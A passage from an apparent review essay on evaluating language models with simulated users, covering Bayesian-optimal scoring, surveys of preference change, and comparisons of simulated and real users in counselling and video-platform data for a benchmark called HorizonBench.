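An evaluator can compare a model's answer with the best inference the evidence allows, which is a probability for each possible state, so that no single value is treated as the only acceptable answer. In the worked example, the conversation supported a 67% probability for stories and 33% for plans. A model that reported those probabilities would do as well as possible, even though the recorded state is plans.

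*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task simple enough that the best inference can be calculated exactly. An assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which flight the user chose. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the 624 possible users differ in how strongly they prefer high or low values of each. The researchers compared language models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice.

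After each round, the program and the models both recommended flights from 100 new sets. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Who recommends | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

After one round, even the Bayesian Assistant is wrong 42% of the time, because one choice of flight is compatible with many different users. Grading with an ordinary answer key would count all of those errors against it. Llama 3 70B, the best of the untrained models, finishes 42 points short of a perfect score but only 23 short of what the evidence allows. These models are old by now, but they still illustrate how the program's score can be used to separate a reader's mistakes from the limits of the evidence. Gemma's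 score stayed flat when the evidence supported an improvement of 23 points, so the failure is plainly the model's.

Training a model on the best inferences also worked better than training it on the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma on the recommendations of an assistant that knew the user's preferences and was always right, and another on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, many of which were wrong. After five rounds, the first copy was right 61% of the time and the second 76%. The ordering was the same for two other models. An assistant that already knows the user's preferences recommends the right flight in the first round, before it has any evidence, so a model can't learn from it how to infer preferences from evidence.

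Counting correct recommendations still hides how confident a model was. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compare the probabilities themselves. In one of their tasks, a model reads 50 film ratings by an invented user and says how likely the user is to belong to each of four types, which the researchers derived from real ratings on MovieLens. They measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the exact ones as

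distance = ½ Σ |p_model(k) − p_exact(k)|

where k runs over the four types. A distance of 0 means that the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap. Applied to the December request, a model that gave plans a probability of 80% would be at a distance of 0.47. A model that gave plans 35% would be at 0.02, although HorizonBench would mark its preferred answer, the story, as wrong.

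Within the Llama family, a model with 70 billion parameters inferred the user's type better than one with 3 billion, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.61. But its prediction of how the user would rate a new film was further from what the evidence supported, with a distance of 0.53 compared with 0.28. Some distance was unavoidable, because the models received only each type's average rating for a film, while the exact calculation used the full spread of ratings.

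Exact probabilities are available in these tasks because known formulas produce the choices and ratings that serve as evidence. Qiu and colleagues found it too difficult to build a Bayesian Assistant for shopping among real products, so they used a model trained directly on that task as a stand-in for the upper limit. Samanta and colleagues also have no exact answer for their tasks in ordinary language, where they check whether a model's verdict on a quarrel stays the same when the user tells the same facts apologetically or defensively. For HorizonBench, an exact calculation would need the probability that a user in each possible state would have written the whole history, but the generator produces the text with a language model and doesn't record that probability.

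The ideal reader is also ideal only when its assumptions hold. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. The Bayesian Assistant did much worse with them than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The language models that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant did better than it did.

HorizonBench could adopt part of this approach without calculating the best inference. Models could give a probability for each of the five values, and an evaluator could score those probabilities against the designated value using a measure such as squared error. Over many questions, a reader would get the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. If plans is the designated value in a third of the cases that look like Mei Ling's, a reader who always gives it 33% has an average squared error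 of 0.22, while one who is always certain of stories has an error of 0.33. However, the questions would have to include changed preferences as often as the histories do. Otherwise, a reader whose probabilities were right for the histories would score worse because they didn't match the selection of questions.

Dey and colleagues avoid using probabilities in their benchmark by accepting a question to the user as a reply when the evidence is uncertain. In their own check on 500 dialogues, people chose an acceptable reply 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A conversation that leaves the user's preference unclear can be a fair test, because a model can pass by asking about it.

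## Measurements of real users and comparisons with simulated ones

A careful reader might recover a simulated user's preference from her conversations even if no real person behaves as she does. How much this lack of realism matters depends on what the conversations are for. Researchers can use them to show that a model has a failure under stated conditions. If gpt-6-astra keeps offering stories to a user whose conversations indicate that she prefers action plans, it has that failure whether or not anyone like Mei Ling exists. To estimate how often the failure occurs among real users, researchers also need the simulated users to resemble real ones.

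A model's error rate on a benchmark can differ greatly from its error rate with real users. With the full history, gpt-6-astra chose the outdated option on 29.5% of the questions it received about changed preferences. Such questions make up 59% of HorizonBench, so at that rate it would choose the outdated option on about 17% of all questions. If only 5% of real requests depended on a preference that had changed without comment, it would make this error on about 1.5% of real requests, assuming they are as hard as the benchmark's filtered questions.

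### How often people's preferences changed

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often a life event should change a simulated user's preferences. The participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart, and gave 83,024 ratings in total. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences, on matters such as food, social settings and risk, using a seven-point scale. They also named something new they planned to do before the next survey and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated those six preferences again.

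For event e, let Δ_ej be the number of points by which the rating of preference j moved, up or down. Li and colleagues count how many of the six ratings moved by at least c points, and then work out the share of events for which that count is between two and five:

K_e(c) = number of the six preferences with Δ_ej ≥ c

p(c) = (number of events with 2 ≤ K_e(c) ≤ 5) / N

The analysis covered the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had all six ratings at both surveys. With c = 3, the share was 17.5%, or about 82 events, with a 95% interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The generator's rate of 15% is within this interval.

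The limits of two and five match the number of preferences the generator changes at once. An event doesn't count if only one rating moved by three points after it, or if all six did, so the 17.5% is not the share of events after which at least one rating changed.

It also depends heavily on the threshold:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events | Average number of ratings that moved in those events | Average size of those moves |
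|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 points |

Li and colleagues set the threshold at three points to capture large changes, but a threshold of two or four would have produced a very different generator. Changes in ratings also don't correspond exactly to the changes the generator makes, which replace one value with another, such as stories with action plans. Somebody whose liking for stories falls from 7 to 4 may still prefer them to plans, while somebody else may switch after a drop of one point.

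The table also gives a rough estimate of how often a single preference changes. If 17.5% of events moved an average of 2.61 ratings out of six, each rating had at least a 7.6% chance of moving by three points. The true figure is higher because this leaves out events that moved only one rating or all six. Replacing the 15% assumed in the earlier worked example with 7.6% raises the probability that its user still prefers stories after three events from 67% to 80%.

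### What else could have moved the ratings

People's ratings also move when nothing has happened to them, and the estimate has no comparison period to show how often. Suppose each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving by three points between surveys because of mood or a careless click. Two to five of the six would then move that much 18% of the time, even if events had no effect.

This may not be the whole explanation, because the events that qualified had 2.61 moved ratings on average, compared with the 2.2 expected under independent noise. The moves would cluster like this if an event shifted several related preferences, or if a participant hurried through one of the surveys.

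Some participants rated six preferences before an event that was then cancelled or postponed. Li and colleagues leave these events out of their estimate, but they could provide a partial comparison group. If ratings changed nearly as often after cancelled events as after events that took place, the events would explain little of the change. The comparison would be imperfect, because a cancelled trip might still change how someone feels about travel, but it would be much better than having no comparison group.

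Several features of the survey probably raised the rate. Participants picked preferences they expected the event to affect and forecast their later ratings, which may have encouraged them to look for changes. They gave the second rating within about two weeks of the event, when some of the effect may have been excitement that soon faded. In HorizonBench, however, a changed preference stays changed until another event alters it. Later surveys repeated the questions about earlier events, so the data could show how many changes lasted, but the calibration uses only the first two ratings.

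Other features of the study make it hard to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. Every event was one the participant had planned, and an unexpected event such as a restaurant fire might change more than a new exercise class would. Almost all the participants were under 40, and 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who do that work may give steadier ratings than most, or they may have learned to get through surveys quickly.

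All of this could make estimates of how often an assistant will encounter a changed preference less reliable. It matters much less for the experiment in which adding one sentence raised gpt-6-astra's accuracy by 22 points, because that experiment used the same questions with and without the sentence. The result would hold whether preferences changed after 5% of events or 50%.

### How much one person varies

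A preference can also vary from one situation to the next without any lasting change. The Reddit study by Harry and colleagues is the evidence that Li and colleagues cite for this, but it is weaker than it looks. It measures the share of variance that comes from stable differences between people:

share between people = Var(τ) / [Var(τ) + Var(σ) + Var(ε)]

Here τ is a person's stable level, σ is the effect of the situation and ε is measurement error. The share averaged 26 to 28%, leaving the within-person 72 to 74% mentioned earlier. They argued that noise did not explain this, since it would not give such similar figures for every dimension.

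With three posts per person, however, chance alone could produce this result. Suppose people don't differ at all and every score is random, with a variance of 1. The averages of three posts would still differ from person to person, with a variance of 1/3. An analyst who mistook this variation for real differences between people would attribute (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25% of the variance to them, and would get about the same share on every dimension.

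Harry and colleagues accept that their method inflates the share and call 26% a likely upper bound. *Personas Are Not People*, which has the same first author, corrects for the inflation and gets about 1% for the five main personality traits. That low figure probably reflects noise in the scores more than it reflects people. Scores from single posts seem to barely identify who wrote them, and if so, they can't show how much the situation matters either.

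Another result from the study has the same weakness. Harry and colleagues sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7% of users appeared in at least two types across their three posts. If each post were assigned to one of the six types at random, with equal probability, 97.2% of users would appear in at least two.

The conclusion may still be right. According to *Personas Are Not People*, decades of personality research also find that most variation in trait-related behaviour is within persons. In a benchmark of changing preferences, a difference between two situations can therefore look like a change over time. For example, a real user who wants stories in September and steps in December may want each on different kinds of evening, with no change in preference between the two months.

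Simulated people seem to vary too little from one situation to another. *Personas Are Not People* had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the Reddit users from fixed written profiles and rate their personality in each situation. Differences between people then made up 91% of the variance, or 80% when the instructions also mentioned the situation. Some of the gap between these figures and the 1% for real users comes from measurement, since the model rated the traits directly while the real users' scores were noisy estimates from their posts. But a user who behaves almost identically everywhere is easier to learn about than a real one, so an assistant's success with such users would overstate how well it does in practice.

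A different simulation method, which first uses the situation to choose an identity for the model to act out, such as parent or employee, lowered the average to 29%. It did not make the simulated users more like the particular people they represented. The correlation between how a real person departed from the expected pattern and how their simulated version did was 0.004, compared with 0.026 for the fixed profiles.

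### Whether simulated patients respond to counsellors

Users also react to what an assistant says, and a fixed profile or list of preferences doesn't capture those reactions. Counselling is a good place to study them because a patient's distress should depend partly on the counsellor's replies. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten sets of counselling dialogues.

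ESConv is the only fully real set. It contains 1,300 text chats between people with a personal difficulty and crowdworkers trained to support them. Two sets are partly real. In AnnoMI, people act out counselling sessions for training videos. PsyDial keeps edited messages from real counsellors but has a language model write new ones for the patients. Language models wrote both sides of the other seven sets.

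Gong and colleagues used a language model to label the emotion in each message, then converted the patients' emotions into distress scores. In ESConv, 95.2% of patients began in a negative state and 67.3% ended in a positive one. The share ending in a positive state was roughly similar in some synthetic sets, such as CACTUS (78.2%), but differed more in others. It was 88.2% in PsyChain and 7.2% in one set in which two models talked to each other without a length limit in their instructions.

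A similar ending can hide a different conversation. To find out whether the counsellor's replies made any difference along the way, Gong and colleagues calculated the conditional mutual information between the counsellor's message and the patient's next state:

I(X; Y′ | Y) = Σ p(x, y, y′) log₂ [p(y′ | x, y) / p(y′ | y)]

Y is the patient's current distress (low, medium or high), X is the counsellor's strategy, such as a question or reassurance, and Y′ is the patient's distress in the next message. The sum runs over every combination of the three. If knowing the strategy doesn't help predict the patient's next distress level, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and the result is zero.

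The measure is in bits. For example, suppose counsellors use two strategies equally often with very distressed patients. If 62% of patients improve after one and 38% after the other, the measure is about 0.04 bits. If the figures are 54% and 46%, it is about 0.005 bits.

With limited data, the measure comes out above zero even when the strategy has no effect, so Gong and colleagues shuffle the counsellors' messages among moments when patients were equally distressed, recalculate the measure, and subtract the average result from the original. Timing can also make a strategy look effective. If counsellors always start with questions and end with encouragement, while patients always start upset and end hopeful, encouragement will seem to work even if patients ignore it. To remove this effect, they shuffle messages only within the same fifth of a conversation.

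They repeated the calculation with the counsellor's emotion in place of the strategy. The table gives both results for most of the sets.

| Dialogues | Who wrote them | Strategy (bits) | Emotion (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | People acting out sessions | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, edited; patients by a model | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | One model, from a treatment plan | 0.040 | 0.009 |
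| PsychEval | One model, from a treatment plan | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| SimPsyDial | Two models talking to each other | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | Several models working together | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Dual Agent | Two models talking to each other | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Gong and colleagues split one of their own sets in two for this comparison, bringing the number of synthetic sets to eight. All eight scored significantly lower than ESConv on emotion, and six scored lower on strategy.

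CACTUS and PsychEval, in which a single model wrote both sides from a plan, are the exceptions on strategy. Gong and colleagues suggest that the plan produced the connection. If the plan says that a piece of advice will work, the model can write the advice and the relief together. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a high score doesn't prove that a simulated patient is responding to the counsellor.

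A low score is hard to interpret too. Both speakers in AnnoMI are people, yet its strategy score is lower than SimPsyDial's and significantly lower than ESConv's. Its patients are acting, and many of the sessions are about changing a habit rather than relieving distress. Still, the result suggests that the score depends on the kind of conversation as well as on whether a person or a model wrote it. ESConv is also an unusual standard because its supporters are peers who often talk about their own lives, which professional counsellors avoid, and most of the synthetic sets imitate professionals. Comparing simulated patients with real patients of professional counsellors would be fairer, but those transcripts are mostly private.

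### Attempts to make the patients more responsive

Gong and colleagues then tried to fix each problem by adding a description of the desired behaviour to the instructions. For each problem, they had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original instructions and 100 with the added description. In one description, they specified that the patient's next emotion should depend on how warm and well judged the counsellor's last message was.

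| Measure | Original instructions | Added passage | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who end in a positive state | 53% | 58% | 67.3% |
| Point in the conversation where recovery starts (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Information from the counsellor's strategy (bits) | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Information from the counsellor's emotion (bits) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Average change in distress after a counsellor's message | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.041 |

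The instructions made the overall course of the conversations more like that of the real ones, but did little for the response to each message. Three newer models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had the same difficulty, and each closed less than 15% of the gap on every one of the three measures of response. The improvement in overall course didn't fully extend to the newer models either. In GPT-6.1 Sol's conversations, the added passage moved the start of recovery from 0.59 to 0.43, further from the real value.

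In all these attempts, one model wrote the whole conversation in a single pass. They show that extra instructions don't fix this method, but they leave open whether training would help or whether two separate models would respond better to the same instructions.

The finding is a serious problem for anyone who trains an assistant on simulated reactions. In Mind2Dialogue, for example, each reply from the assistant can change the user's state. If the simulated user would have cheered up whatever the assistant said, the assistant may wrongly learn that its reply worked. The finding also makes estimates of how often real conversations go well less reliable. It matters less for showing that a model fails on a HorizonBench question, because the history is complete before the test begins and the user never reacts to the chosen reply.

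### Real and simulated users of a video platform

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (April 2026) compares simulated users with records of what people did, rather than with what people wrote in counselling. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains 2.12 million actions by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, over three months in 2025. The actions include watching, searching, buying and talking to customer service.

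One comparison concerns how fast users' interests drift. A language model assigned each item that a user interacted with to a category of interest. The drift between two consecutive days is

1 − (categories present on both days) / (categories present on either day)

If a user looks at sport, cooking and news on Monday, then cooking, news and travel on Tuesday, the two days share two of the four categories, so the drift is 0.5. The average drift was 0.63 for the real users and 0.17 for the simulated users in LoCoMo.

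LoCoMo's developers generated very long dialogues from timelines of events so that they could test models' memory of things said much earlier. The low figure makes LoCoMo a poor source for estimating how fast real people's interests change, but not a bad memory test, since a memory test doesn't need realistic daily changes in interest. People may also sample many more topics in a day on a video platform than they would bring up in conversation.

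The average drift of 0.63 may mostly reflect ordinary variety in people's interests, so it doesn't show that their preferences change rapidly. Someone with ten fixed interests who looked at five of them at random each day would have an average drift of 0.65. The measure can't distinguish varied interests from changing ones. The figure therefore doesn't conflict with the survey, in which large changes followed only a minority of events.

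OmniBehavior also tests whether a language model can predict a particular user's next action from that user's record. In one test, where chance is 50%, Qwen3-235B ranked an action the user took above one they didn't take 67% of the time with the user's own history, 52% with no history, and 49% with someone else's history. Real records therefore contain information about the individual. Even the best of the 11 models, however, scored 44.6 overall, compared with 56.1 for people who did a sample of the same tasks.

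The models tended to make simulated users too positive. These users liked, shared or bought things too often, whereas such actions made up less than 10% of cases among real users. In customer service conversations, real customers were often angry, while the simulated ones stayed neutral or polite. A company that used such simulations to predict complaints would expect too few, and an assistant trained on them would get little practice with dissatisfied people.

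The simulated users were also too much alike. For real users, the typical difference between two parts of one person's record was about 0.29 times the difference between two people. For simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so two parts of one user's record differed nearly as much as the records of two different users. This seems to contradict *Personas Are Not People*, where simulated people with fixed profiles differed too much from one another. The results probably differ because those models received a written description of each person's traits and exaggerated them, whereas the OmniBehavior models had to infer each person's distinctive traits from thousands of actions and defaulted to an average person. HorizonBench's generator also supplies each preference in words, so its users are more likely to be too consistent than too similar.

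### Whether results carry over to real users

Unrealistic simulated users could still help researchers choose between assistants if the assistant that performs best with them also performs best with real users. None of the comparisons above tests this directly.

Rankings on HorizonBench are fairly stable from one set of simulated users to another, with some large exceptions. The five models that scored highest on the questions written by Gemini 3 Flash were all among the top six on o3's questions. The other model in o3's top six was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came second on o3's questions but fourteenth on Gemini's. An evaluator who used only o3's users would have considered it one of the best models for this task. Agreement between two sets of simulated users is weak evidence about real people if both sets have the same faults.

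In the flight experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the Bayesian Assistant beat the language models trained to copy it when the users were simulated, but lost to them when the users were real. Although the experiment covered only one narrow task, the explanation applies generally. If an assistant fits the simulator's assumptions perfectly, its performance can fall the most when real users don't meet those assumptions.

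*Personas Are Not People* shows how fragile simulated users' agreement with real people can be. It tried to reproduce a published survey in which 829 Black adults in the United States rated advertisements for a clinical trial. Respondents with high trust in the healthcare system and those with high distrust both responded less favourably than neutral respondents to an advertisement about blood pressure, relative to the other themes. The paper expresses this as six effects, all negative but not all statistically significant.

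Simulated people whose profiles specified a fixed level of trust matched the direction of five of the six effects. When an additional sentence in the instructions named the advertisement's theme, they matched none. Guessing would match three on average. A researcher who had tried only the first version might have concluded that the simulation worked. But when the analysis used a different baseline, the first version matched only two or three.

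The real survey exposed the problem, but HorizonBench has no equivalent check on how a life event changes a user's preferences. A language model decided that running for City Council would make Mei Ling prefer action plans to stories, and the annotators' agreement with such choices shows only that people expect these changes. People who run for office may not change this way. If they don't, a model that does well on HorizonBench has learned what people expect of one another, and its advantage could disappear with real users.

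A wrong direction would also affect the more modest use of generated data. HorizonBench can still show that a model fails to draw a conclusion most readers would draw. But if real candidates for office usually still want stories, then sending the story, as the model does with Mei Ling, would be right for most of them.

In a direct test, real people would use several assistants for months, privately report their current preferences from time to time, and rate replies without knowing which assistant wrote them. Researchers could then compare the resulting ranking of the assistants with the one from simulated users. The repeated questions might affect people's preferences, so some participants would need to answer only at the end.
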